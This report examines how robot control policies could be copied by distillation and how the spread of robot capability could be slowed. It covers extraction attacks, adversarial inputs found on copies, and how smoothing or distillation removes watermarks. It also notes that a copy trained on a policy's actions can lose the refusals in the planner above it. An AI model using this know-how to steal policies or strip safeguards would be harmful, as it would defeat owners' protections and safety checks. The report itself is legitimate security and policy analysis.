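Companies that sell access to closed language models keep the weights in data centers, and customers receive only text. Parts of a robot policy can't run there. Figure's Helix 02 issues 1,000 motor commands a second, while a round trip to a distant data center usually takes tens of milliseconds, so the motor layer has to run on the robot. The VLA above it can run on a server if each chunk of actions covers a full second of motion, because the server can compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. But the robot then depends on its network connection, which gives customers a reason to want the whole policy on site.

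Physical Intelligence runs its customers' models on its own servers, while Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs on the robot's hardware. In 2025, Google let any developer use its planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, over a network, but offered the matching vision-language-action model only to selected partners. Providers may also deliver a policy as a sealed package that a partner runs on site without seeing the weights, according to *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

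A developer can protect a policy's weights by encrypting them in storage and using a processor that decrypts them only internally. This makes theft much harder, but the robot still has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the buyer may keep the machine for years where the developer can't see it. Every robot in a fleet may carry the same file, so a thief may need to break the protection on only one.

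Distillation can make a policy's weights easier to steal. When a developer shrinks a policy to fit on the robot's computer, the smaller policy's weights sit on a machine that the customer owns instead of on a server. A thief would get only this smaller policy, and would still have to adapt it to any other type of robot.

### Copying small controllers

Three studies tested what a copier can learn from behavior alone. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) used CartPole, a simulated cart that moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The copier watched the target policy without interfering, but also saw its rewards and had a replica of the simulator. The copies learned from up to 5,000 observations, or ten full episodes, and then practised for 100,000 steps, but still hadn't converged to an optimal policy.

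Even a copy too imperfect to be useful as a product can create a security problem for the original. Behzadan and Hsu searched for small changes to the input that misled a copy, then tested the same changes on the original. For one target policy, about 175 changes per 500-step episode also misled the original when the copy had learned from 5,000 observations, compared with about 3 when it had learned from 1,000.

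*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reports much closer copies on the same task. The copier could run the target policy and see its inputs and actions, but didn't know its design or training method. The best copies earned the same reward as the target. For one type of target, the copy's action probabilities nearly matched the target's in 97 percent of the situations tested.

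Before copying a policy, Chen and colleagues had to identify the type of algorithm that had trained it, which they did correctly 82 percent of the time on CartPole. Copies based on the wrong type rarely earned high rewards. The researchers say the imitation step took resources comparable to training a new model from scratch, so someone who only wanted a working policy would have saved little.

In *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023) gave the copier approximate knowledge of the reward and the physics, plus 150 observations of the controller at work. For a simulated pendulum, they computed 2,047 candidate controllers from the reward and physics, and the observations typically ruled out all but about four. In one run, the best candidate's torque was off by at most 0.037 in the situations they sampled, on a scale from −2 to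 2. The result was much worse for a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, where the best candidate's force was off by as much as 0.463 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The method can't scale to a VLA because it samples combinations of parameter values. The pendulum controller had 11 parameters. With only two possible values each, 30 parameters would give more than a billion combinations, and π0.5 has billions of parameters.

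In the tests that measured how closely a copy matched its target, the controllers received at most four numbers as input, and each either chose between two moves or set a single force. Chen and colleagues also copied controllers for the video game Pong, which has six possible moves, but they used those copies only to find inputs that misled the originals and didn't report how well the copies played. A VLA receives camera images and an instruction, and may return 50 actions with seven or more numbers each. These studies therefore show that copying from behavior is possible in principle, but give little indication of how difficult it would be for a modern robot.

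### No published case for a VLA

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use large pretrained models. Its categories of risk include poisoned training data, misleading instructions, objects that confuse the cameras, and tests that reveal whether a recording was in the training data, but not copying the policy itself.

In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether a hidden ownership mark would survive distillation. They trained students to imitate π0.5 and LingBot-VA, a model that chooses an action after predicting how the scene will change. For π0.5, they took existing demonstrations, replaced the recorded actions with π0.5's own, and trained a student on the result. But they had π0.5's weights, and the student appears to have been a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model. Someone copying a closed model would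 have to start from a different one.

Other experiments suggest that outputs would be enough to copy narrow skills. Lu and colleagues' student models learned from π0.5's finished action chunks, and Ni and colleagues got most of the benefit of distillation without matching the teacher's internal velocities. However, both groups could also prepare their teachers as they liked. Researchers who want a teacher can download one, so few have had a reason to try copying a closed policy. The lack of a published theft is therefore weak evidence that it can't be done.

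### How robot queries differ from text queries

A customer of a language model can send thousands of prompts at once, but a policy sealed inside a robot and connected to live cameras produces actions only as fast as the robot moves. At one action chunk per second, a robot that never stopped would produce 86,400 chunks a day. Many would be nearly redundant because the scene changes little from one second to the next.

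A policy on a server may not have this limit, since a customer could send it stored images. Liu and colleagues relabeled demonstrations without having to move a robot. But stored images don't show the situations a new student will get into by mistake. To collect images of those situations, the copier needs a robot or a good simulator in which the student can act. With a robot, somebody also has to reset the objects after each attempt. With a language model, the copier can create a new situation by typing a prompt.

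Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, argue that distillation may be unattractive to a thief, though they did not test this. They reason that developers train valuable policies on vast and varied data, often from many robots, and that a copier with only a few robots or rate-limited access to a service may be unable to reproduce those policies at a reasonable cost.

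The argument is convincing for copying everything a general policy can do, but less so for copying a single skill. Lu and colleagues' student policy learned to put pens in a cup from fewer than 200 episodes. A competitor that wants a robot to do one factory task doesn't have to copy the rest of the policy. A customer may even have recorded the demonstrations for that task, because services such as Physical Intelligence's fine-tune their models on customers' data.

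### Logs and published recordings

A company that operates a robot can often log its camera images and motor commands. A robot that repeats a job once a minute produces about 10,000 recordings a week at no extra cost. Xu and colleagues needed only 45 recordings of a specialist policy to teach OpenVLA to plug in a connector every time.

Such logs can therefore be enough to copy a routine job onto the same type of robot. They are much less useful for copying the policy's ability to recover from mistakes or do other jobs. Even 10,000 recordings of a smooth routine contain few mistakes to recover from, as was true of the kart laps Ross and colleagues recorded.

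Developers also publish recordings so that others can test policies on them. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) proposes changing the images in these recordings slightly, in ways that predict the recorded action. Existing policies would still get similar scores, but new policies trained on the recordings would learn the wrong thing, because they could use the changes as a shortcut to predict the action.

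A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose an image gives a slightly noisy estimate of the cup's position, and the hidden change encodes the correct action exactly. A student that minimizes squared error learns

predicted action = 0 × (cup position) + 1 × (hidden change).

The student's error on the altered recordings is zero. On a real robot the hidden change is absent, so the student always predicts zero, wherever the cup is. In real-robot trials on two tasks, policies trained on the protected recordings never succeeded. However, this method protects only the recordings that an owner publishes, because a customer's own cameras take unaltered pictures.

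### Video of another company's robot

Someone without access to the robot might still film it or download its promotional videos. Video can reveal a robot's motion in some detail. Amir and colleagues estimated the joint speeds of a simulated running robot from a side view, accurately enough to detect a secret signal in its movements. But they had a fixed camera with a clear view, and they only had to check for a signal they already knew. Working out every command from the same video would be much harder, especially if the controller's stiffness is unknown, because very different joint targets could then produce the same movement.

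A model can learn from video of a robot without recovering the commands that moved it. In the DreamZero experiment, however, video of a different robot doing unfamiliar tasks helped only about as much as video of people doing them. This suggests the model learned what to do with the objects rather than how the other robot's policy worked.

A company that films a competitor's robot folding shirts may therefore gain little more than it would from filming a person. It could learn a good order for the folds, but it would still need a policy to control its own robot. The experiment used video made for research, and edited promotional clips would probably be less useful.

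### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that helps an owner prove where a policy came from. It doesn't prevent copying, but it can make resale riskier.

Liu and colleagues hide theirs in the random noise from which a diffusion or flow-matching policy produces its actions. For a few chunks in each episode, the policy uses

marked noise = √(1 − β²) × ordinary noise + β × secret noise,

where a secret key generates the second term and β sets the strength of the mark. Both kinds of noise have a variance of 1, so the marked noise has a variance of (1 − β²) + β² = 1 and looks like ordinary noise to anyone without the key. To check a suspect robot, the owner records its actions, searches for the noise that would make the original policy produce them, and compares that noise with the key.

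One episode may give only weak evidence, but the separation between marked and unmarked policies grows with the square root of the number of episodes. With 16 episodes, Liu and colleagues detected the mark every time in all four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 percent, but the actual rate was 2.4 percent in one combination. They warn against relying too heavily on the method in legal disputes because its guarantees are based on experiments rather than a mathematical proof.

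Heavily distorting the robot's commands could hide the mark. On one combination, strong smoothing or jitter cut the detection rate below 20 percent even with 64 episodes, while the robot still succeeded about 95 percent of the time. The mark is also in the noise, not the weights, so it identifies only a service that still runs the owner's sealed software.

Distillation removes a watermark hidden in the noise of a policy's actions. When Liu and colleagues trained students on a marked teacher's actions, their test could no longer tell these students from unmarked ones. A student learns how actions depend on observations, and the secret noise adds no repeatable pattern to that relationship. A cruder mark that did repeat survived better, with detection scores of 0.74 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it allowed far fewer distinct keys and no longer looked exactly like ordinary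 noise, so an owner who wants distilled copies to inherit the mark has to hide it less well. Chen and colleagues' copies of CartPole policies also lost the originals' watermarks, which were secret responses to unusual situations.

An owner can detect Amir and colleagues' watermark by observing how a suspect robot moves, without access to the robot itself. The watermark concentrates the policy's random variation in a secret range of frequencies, so it requires a policy that acts partly at random. About 50 seconds of motion was enough for reliable detection on a real wheeled robot tracked by motion-capture cameras, and detection from video worked in simulation.

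The two groups disagree about how easily a thief could filter out such a mark. Amir and colleagues argue that a filter would also remove useful movement, and show this for an artificial policy with 60 percent of its motion in the secret range. But they advise owners to choose a range that the robot's normal motion uses little, where a filter would do much less harm. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler mark in a narrow range. For π0.5, filtering cut single-episode detection from 82 to 17 percent and changed the actions only modestly. This result is more relevant to an owner who follows Amir and colleagues' advice, although Liu and colleagues did not test that exact method.

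Developers who release their weights need a mark inside the network. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one into a VLA by hiding messages in its training images. To check a suspect model, the owner swaps in a secret component that activates the mark and uses a separate classifier to detect it. The researchers report that the mark survives several kinds of adaptation. However, the owner cannot run this check just by watching the robot, because it requires access to the suspect model.

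### Servers, random actions and contracts

Keeping the policy on a server is the strongest protection for the weights and lets the owner monitor how customers use it. But monitoring may not reveal a copier. Chen and colleagues point out that their copier used only ordinary situations, which makes its queries hard to distinguish from normal use.

Behzadan and Hsu suggest that a robot choose at random among actions that only slightly reduce its performance, so that each observation reveals less about its policy. They did not test this defense. A robot inserting a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance has little room for random movement, and a copier with enough data can average the randomness out. If each action is off by a random 1 millimetre, the average over 100 similar situations is off by only about 0.1 millimetres. The defense might work better against a copier with little data. In Zhang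 and colleagues' experiments, student policies performed very poorly when they learned from noisy actions instead of the intended ones.

Contracts can forbid customers to open the robot or train other policies on its outputs. A robot supplier may be able to enforce such terms more easily than a language-model company, because it often knows who its customers are and where their robots are. By contrast, Anthropic accused companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. But the robot supplier still needs evidence of copying, and a student policy trained on logs of one factory task may look much like a policy that the customer trained independently.

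## By what other routes does robot capability spread?

Robot capability spreads mostly through things that people can download or rent: the weights of several capable robot policies, data and simulators for training new ones, and access to general-purpose AI models that can operate a robot or write software for it. Distillation is useful when a downloaded policy is too large or too slow, or when a skill exists only in someone's private policy. But it usually isn't the easiest way to start on a simple job.

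### Open-weight robot models

In 2024, OpenVLA set an early pattern for open robot models by providing downloadable weights and tools for fine-tuning them. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions it alongside SmolVLA, a much smaller model from Hugging Face that its developers wanted to make affordable to train. Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA and several Chinese groups have since released stronger models.

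These models run on fairly ordinary computers. Physical Intelligence distributes its open models through a code repository called openpi. According to Jayaraj, running one takes more than 8 gigabytes of GPU memory. Fine-tuning takes 22.5 gigabytes with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and 70 gigabytes if it updates all the weights. A high-end gaming card is therefore enough for everything except full fine-tuning, which needs a data-center GPU that rents for a few dollars an hour.

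In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models learn new jobs by fine-tuning five open VLAs on 20 tasks across four types of robot. Every model got the same 100 demonstrations per task, and each task was tested in 25 trials. π0.5 succeeded in 78 percent of trials on the SO-101, a low-cost arm, 84 percent on a Franka and 94 percent on a pair of YAM arms. At the price assumed earlier, 100 demonstrations cost about $117 and take an afternoon to record. A small company can therefore get a robot to do a short, repeated job fairly well without copying anyone's private policy.

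It is hard to know in advance which model to download. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 did slightly better than π0.5 on the SO-101, scoring 82 percent, but scored only 42 percent on the Franka. On one task with the YAM arms, the evaluators stopped testing it after nine trials for safety. Nguyen and colleagues found that the agreement between rankings on different robots was 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

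π0.5 dates from 2025, so it has stayed competitive for an unusually long time. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* attributes this partly to its training on tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data. Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from that data without having to collect it.

NVIDIA's next release, GR00T 2, may reduce the work further. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 71 percent of attempts across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and in 95 percent after five. Five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of data, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), though a new type of robot also needs some general movement data first. NVIDIA planned to release the weights and code in December 2026. *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026)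 noted that the company had not yet announced a license, which will determine whether other companies can build products on the model. On December 1, NVIDIA listed GR00T 2 among its open models.

### Data, video and simulators

Groups that want to train their own model can start from public data. Nguyen and colleagues used existing datasets for the Franka, SO-101 and YAM arms, and they are publishing their own 2,000 demonstrations. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of first-person human video, about a quarter of the 403,000 hours it says it used to pretrain GR00T 2. It says it also used 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robot data. When NVIDIA increased the amount of human video in a controlled experiment, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent.

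The simulators are free too. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab is open source, and version 3.0 works closely with Newton, an open physics engine that can model cables, cloth and hands with many joints. Docca reports that in one test of camera-guided object handling, the two together trained policies up to 2.5 times as fast as an earlier version. NVIDIA has also published software that turns videos of people into simulated robot demonstrations.

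However, groups with the same tools may not get the same results. Ma and colleagues warn that a strong published model can depend on a fragile training recipe, so a group that can run the model may still fail to train another like it.

### General-purpose models as robot operators

A group may not need a robot policy at all. Models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can operate a robot through a harness, a program that gives the model tools for looking, moving and gripping. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, built a harness that works roughly as follows:

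1. The model receives an instruction, camera images, the positions of the cameras and a description of the robot.
2. It finds the cup in two images and uses the difference between them to compute where the cup is.
3. It chooses a position and angle for the gripper and calls a "move" tool, which guides the arm there in small steps and stops if the arm gets stuck.
4. It receives new images and the remaining position error, then decides whether to continue or try again.

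Locating the cup requires some geometry. For two cameras that point the same way,

distance to the cup = focal length × distance between the cameras / shift,

where the shift is the number of pixels between the cup's positions in the two images. With a focal length of 600 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, a shift of 100 pixels puts the cup 60 centimetres away. If the model misjudges the shift by 5 pixels, the result is off by about 3 centimetres, which is enough to miss a handle. Models often make such mistakes. Even for GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate model in this part of the study, the harness rejected 31.5 percent of location requests because the chosen points didn't match.

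The harness can matter as much as the model. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next succeeded 25 percent of the time with Yuan and colleagues' harness and less than 1 percent with another team's. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 47 percent of the time with the first harness and 22 percent with the second. A harness is ordinary software, so it can spread as easily as any other code.

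General-purpose models are still slow and expensive robot operators. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $21.29 per RoboDojo episode, and Qwen cost $1.09. $21.29 would pay a person earning $30 an hour to operate the robot by remote control for about 43 minutes. GPT-6 Astra is also too slow to catch a falling cup. 易 reports that it took 18.56 seconds per decision on another benchmark, about 150 times as long as the fast version of GR00T 2 takes to predict its next actions.

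Distillation could help here, because a slow model's successful episodes could train a fast policy. Yuan and colleagues designed their harness to record episodes in a common format for this kind of training, but leave the training to future work.

### The gap between open and closed models

There seems to be no public measurement of how far closed VLAs, such as Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5, are ahead of open ones on real robots. The best available evidence is a comparison of open VLAs with closed general-purpose models. Nguyen and colleagues had people at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, make up tasks from whatever was at hand. At each site, two anonymous systems attempted the same task on the same robot, without any training for that task.

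Of these comparisons, 901 were between a closed general-purpose model and an open VLA. The closed model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and 242 were ties. On average, the closed models completed 5.3 percentage points more of the task than the VLAs. Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by 12.1 points and GPT-6 Astra by 11.0, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5.

Yuan and colleagues found a larger gap when they tested open and closed general-purpose models with the same harness. They also included π0.5, which they fine-tuned for the real-robot tests on ten hours of demonstrations per training task.

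| Model | Weights | Score on 19 real-robot tasks, out of 100 | Success on RoboDojo, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.5 | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open | 53.5 | 25.0% |
| π0.5 | Open | 47.75 | 6.9% |

The comparison with π0.5 is somewhat unfair, because the general-purpose models had depth cameras in the real-robot tests and π0.5 didn't. But GPT-6 Astra and Qwen had the same equipment, so the 27-point gap between them is probably real.

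The closed models' lead may not last long, though. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next already did better on RoboDojo than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier closed model that succeeded 19 percent of the time in a smaller test. The earlier Qwen models that Yuan and colleagues tried never succeeded. Epoch AI finds that, across general benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

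Public leaderboards are weaker evidence of the gap than their rankings suggest. In June 2026, the Chinese startup Spirit AI took first place on RoboArena, where volunteers compare policies on real Franka arms. It scored 1,924 points to 1,881 for NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Spirit has published a VLA on GitHub, and NVIDIA describes its Cosmos 3 models as open. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to judge policies did not finish their assigned evaluations. RoboArena now marks models with few evaluations, including Spirit's.

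RoboChallenge, another real-robot benchmark, has 30 tasks on four types of robot. According to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), developers can enter a separate model for every task or one model per robot, which is much harder. *A1* (2026) presents a model built without closed data or code. It succeeded 29 percent of the time and ranked sixth. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports success rates of 33.6 percent for a deliberately simple model and 12.7 percent for π0.5 on 11 of the tasks. However, π0.5 came first on two of the four robots in Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. Small groups can compete, but no single score is enough to show which open model is best.

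### Distilling experience into a playbook

A strong general-purpose model can also teach a cheaper one to use a robot policy. In *Recursive Harness Distillation Across Agents for Robot Manipulation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra practised with the robot policy GR00T N1.7 and wrote a playbook of what it learned. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna then followed the playbook, and Astra revised it after reviewing Luna's attempts. No network's weights changed, so this isn't policy distillation in the usual sense.

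Luna could intervene by rewriting the instruction to the policy, directing the policy's attention to part of the image, or correcting the arm's movement for up to five steps. According to one entry in the playbook, when a policy heads for the destination without the object, Luna should switch to a simple instruction to grasp the object and focus the policy's attention on where the object is now.

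| Who operated GR00T N1.7 | Success in 48 simulated trials |
|---|---|
| Nobody; the policy ran alone | 41.7% |
| Luna without a playbook | 43.8% |
| Luna with Astra's first playbook | 31.3% |
| Luna with Astra's revised playbook | 66.7% |
| Luna with a playbook that Luna wrote and revised | 22.9% |
| Astra with Astra's revised playbook | 79.2% |

The stronger model, Astra, wrote a playbook of advice for the weaker model, Luna, but the advice helped only after Astra had seen how Luna misapplied it and the playbook was revised. This resembles DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert supplies the correct actions for situations the learner reaches while acting on its own. With the revised playbook, Luna cost $0.63 per episode and Astra $3.43.

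On a real Franka arm, Luna and the playbook raised π0.5's success from 28 to 48 of 75 trials. Without the playbook, Luna failed every time because it couldn't correct a recurring offset between where the arm should have gone and where it went. Astra had first adapted the playbook to the new robot, policy and tasks. A playbook is text, so someone could copy it in seconds, but it would probably need similar changes for any other setup.

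Someone with only query access to a policy could use part of this method. They could rewrite the instruction, but they couldn't direct the policy's attention, which requires access to its internals. Success fell most when Kim and colleagues removed instruction rewriting.

### AI agents that write robot software

General-purpose models can also write the software around a policy. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers without robotics expertise split into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, such as connecting to the robot's camera, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team 361.

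In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated these tasks ten months later with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. The model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three attempts. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to a new task. Before the original experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and struggled even to connect to the robot.

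Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but didn't control its pushes well enough to bring the ball back. The experiment shows that setting up an off-the-shelf robot no longer requires much specialist knowledge, but not that Claude could train a walking controller, since the robot came with a working one.

Toolmakers are now building such agents into robot development. In *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development*, Washabaugh (2026) announces support for AI agents in NVIDIA's packages for ROS, a free robot software framework with nearly 1.3 million users. Docca reports that agents can set up training environments in Isaac Lab 3.0, and that the company MicroAGI automates creating and calibrating its simulations. MicroAGI used this approach with reinforcement learning to train GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables.

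If this works widely, it could matter more for the spread of robot skills than cheaper distillation. In the earlier estimate for the peg task, the engineer's time cost far more than the computing. An agent that did most of this work would cut the largest expense, but Docca gives no figures for the time or money saved.

### Robots, parts and people

Software is of little use without a robot, but simple robots have become much cheaper. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes an earlier competition that used a $25,000 mobile robot called Stretch, and suggests that newer kits could replace it for less than a tenth of the price. Cheap hardware can also perform well. The best open model succeeded in 82 percent of trials on the low-cost SO-101, an arm suited to stacking bowls and cubes but not to heavy factory work.

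More complex robots depend on specialized suppliers. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA's reference design for a humanoid combines a body from the Chinese company Unitree, hands from Sharpa in Singapore and NVIDIA's own processor. A group building this robot would need parts from all three companies, however good its software was.

Robots also need people to run and repair them. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators to run trials, reset scenes and judge the results. Expertise still matters too. In *Project Fetch*, a researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers programmed the robot to fetch the ball, which neither of the original teams nor Claude had managed. Hiring such an expert may give a company more than a copied policy would, because the expert can also work on later robots and tasks.

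Jayaraj argues that the most valuable data comes from failures at working sites. A video may show that a robot dropped a part without showing why. To learn from the failure, engineers also need a record of the controller's state, the physical cause and the movement that got the robot working again. Each customer's process is different and contracts often restrict data sharing, so these records stay scattered even when everyone uses the same model.

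### Is software still the bottleneck?

All of this suggests software is no longer the scarce input. If anyone can download a policy and have an AI agent install it, the supply of robots, parts, failure data and maintenance skill will determine how quickly robot capability spreads.

The lead of closed models limits the spread of robot capability less than it may seem to. Although GPT-6 Astra is clearly better at operating robots than the open models tested, people can rent it without having its weights. Its owner can refuse customers, but an open model may catch up within months. Closed vision-language-action models (VLAs) could limit the spread for longer, because companies can keep them for selected partners and nobody outside knows how good they are.

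A bigger problem for the argument is that no available software is reliable in unfamiliar situations. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests without task-specific training, no system, open or closed, completed more than 13 percent of tasks of any type, such as stacking or opening things. The systems succeeded 31 percent of the time on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 percent of the time on those rated 9 or 10. More robots and technicians would fix this only by producing data for better models.

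For a short task that a robot repeats in one place, free software is often good enough to start with, and the robot, the demonstrations and the upkeep cost more than the policy. Software that can handle varied work in unfamiliar places is still scarce for everyone.

Humanoids are a harder case. None of the five open VLAs completed a single trial of any task on the Unitree G1, even after training on 100 demonstrations per task. VIRAL's specialized policy did far better at a different task on the same type of robot, but it took months of engineering in simulation. For now, downloading a general model and fine-tuning it isn't enough, so a group that wants a capable humanoid may need people who can repeat VIRAL's engineering work.

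## Which rules could slow the spread, and what would they miss?

Safety and security rules for robots are likely to do the most good, because they apply whichever policy a robot runs and however its owner got it. But they mainly limit the harm capable robots can cause, and do less to slow the spread. Measures against unauthorized distillation could slow the spread a little, mainly by holding back the general-purpose models that can operate robots. Training-compute thresholds and chip controls miss most robot policies, which take little compute to train and even less to copy.

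### Hijacked robots and lost leads

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, focuses on attackers who take over other people's robots. A criminal could use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone at less personal risk. An organized group could do this repeatedly, and a hostile state could attack infrastructure.

In the paper's most detailed example, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other hijacked vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. The worst scenarios assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and robots that combine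 mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers. The paper does not cover robots that a hostile country builds for its own wars.

Copied policies contribute only indirectly to robot hijacking, because the attacker gets in through a security flaw and the robot already has a policy. But the policy determines what a hijacked robot can physically do, so the same flaw becomes more dangerous as skills such as opening doors spread to cheaper robots.

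Other fears concern competition between countries. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese security agencies already use models from companies accused of distilling American ones. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, adds that copying could weaken the commercial case for investing in frontier AI. Both sources discuss language models, but a robotics company that spent years developing a control policy would have the same complaint.

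A copy may also lack the original's safeguards, as the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) points out. This could easily happen with robots. If the planner is the layer that refuses dangerous requests, a student model trained only on the lower layer's actions learns the skill without the refusals.

### The benefits of wide access

Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of capable robots, such as relieving labor shortages or helping to lift elderly people, to outweigh the risks in most contexts. Wide access brings these benefits to people who could never pretrain a large policy themselves. It can also improve safety by letting more researchers look for failures. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, tested five VLAs that anyone can download and found that all five failed completely on a humanoid.

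A rule that succeeds in slowing the spread will also prevent some useful uses. Ideally it would stop more harmful uses than useful ones, but this is difficult with physical skills such as opening doors, which are as useful to a burglar as to a hospital.

### American measures against distillation

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these measures imposes a penalty. Asia Times quotes the memorandum's concession that models distilled this way "do not replicate the full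 performance of the original".

H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would create penalties. Two House members introduced the bill on April 15. It would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organizations that extract the capabilities of American models, as well as the companies that sell them fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of the attackers, and a committee of government agencies would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, whose members need a license to receive many American products. The president could also freeze their assets.

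The bill is not law because it still needs to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress on November 15 to pass it.

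The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026 is also not binding. It recommends that American AI companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence with each other.

In October, two members of Congress proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing of open models.

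### Do these measures cover robot policies?

The advisory discusses variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, not robot policies, and NSTM-4 refers to frontier AI systems in general. H.R. 8283 is broader. As introduced, it covers "any artificial intelligence model" that meets three conditions:

- its American owner keeps the weights private
- terms of service or a contract govern its use
- customers reach it through an interface that the owner controls, and can't host it themselves without specific authorization.

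Physical Intelligence's hosted service seems to meet all three for models whose weights the company hasn't published. A policy inside a robot the customer owns is a harder case. The table applies the introduced text to several ways of copying an American policy, though the committee's amendments could change some of the answers.

| How the copying happens | Would H.R. 8283 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A foreign company queries the owner's server through fraudulent accounts | Yes |
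| A foreign company pays for the service, then trains a student on the outputs | Yes, if the terms forbid it |
| A foreign company logs the cameras and motors of a robot it bought | Unclear, because the bill defines an attack in terms of "querying" |
| A foreign company films the robot at a trade fair | Probably not |
| A foreign company distills π0.5 from its published weights | No |
| An American company does any of these things | No, because the penalties apply to foreign entities |

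The bill would also be hard to enforce against copying of narrow robot skills. It lets the government infer a copier's purpose from the volume and timing of queries and the use of several accounts. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude stand out by that standard. But Lu and colleagues' largest distillation run for the pens task took about 46 minutes of robot time, or at most about 2,800 queries at one action chunk per second. That many queries would look like an hour of ordinary use.

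CNAS sorts the signs of unauthorized distillation into four kinds: what the customer asks for, who the customer is, where the request comes from, and how the customer behaves over time. A robot company would learn little from the requests themselves, because a copier sends the same kinds of camera images and instructions as any other customer. It would learn more from the customer's identity, because robot suppliers tend to know their customers. If the policy runs on the robot without sending data back, the company receives no signals.

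### Defenses that don't transfer to robots

Altering outputs for suspected distillers is riskier with robots than with language models. A slightly worse answer from a language model wastes a customer's time, but a slightly wrong action from a robot policy may break a part or hit someone. Some honest customers will be flagged by mistake. If a company's detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of 100,000 robot customers, the company would send bad actions to 100 of them.

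Hiding information doesn't work well for robot policies either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its new defenses cut the reasoning distillers can extract by 90 to 99 percent. A company can hide a language model's reasoning and still sell its answers, but a robot must receive its actions in order to move, and a student model can learn from those actions alone.

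### The argument over sanctions

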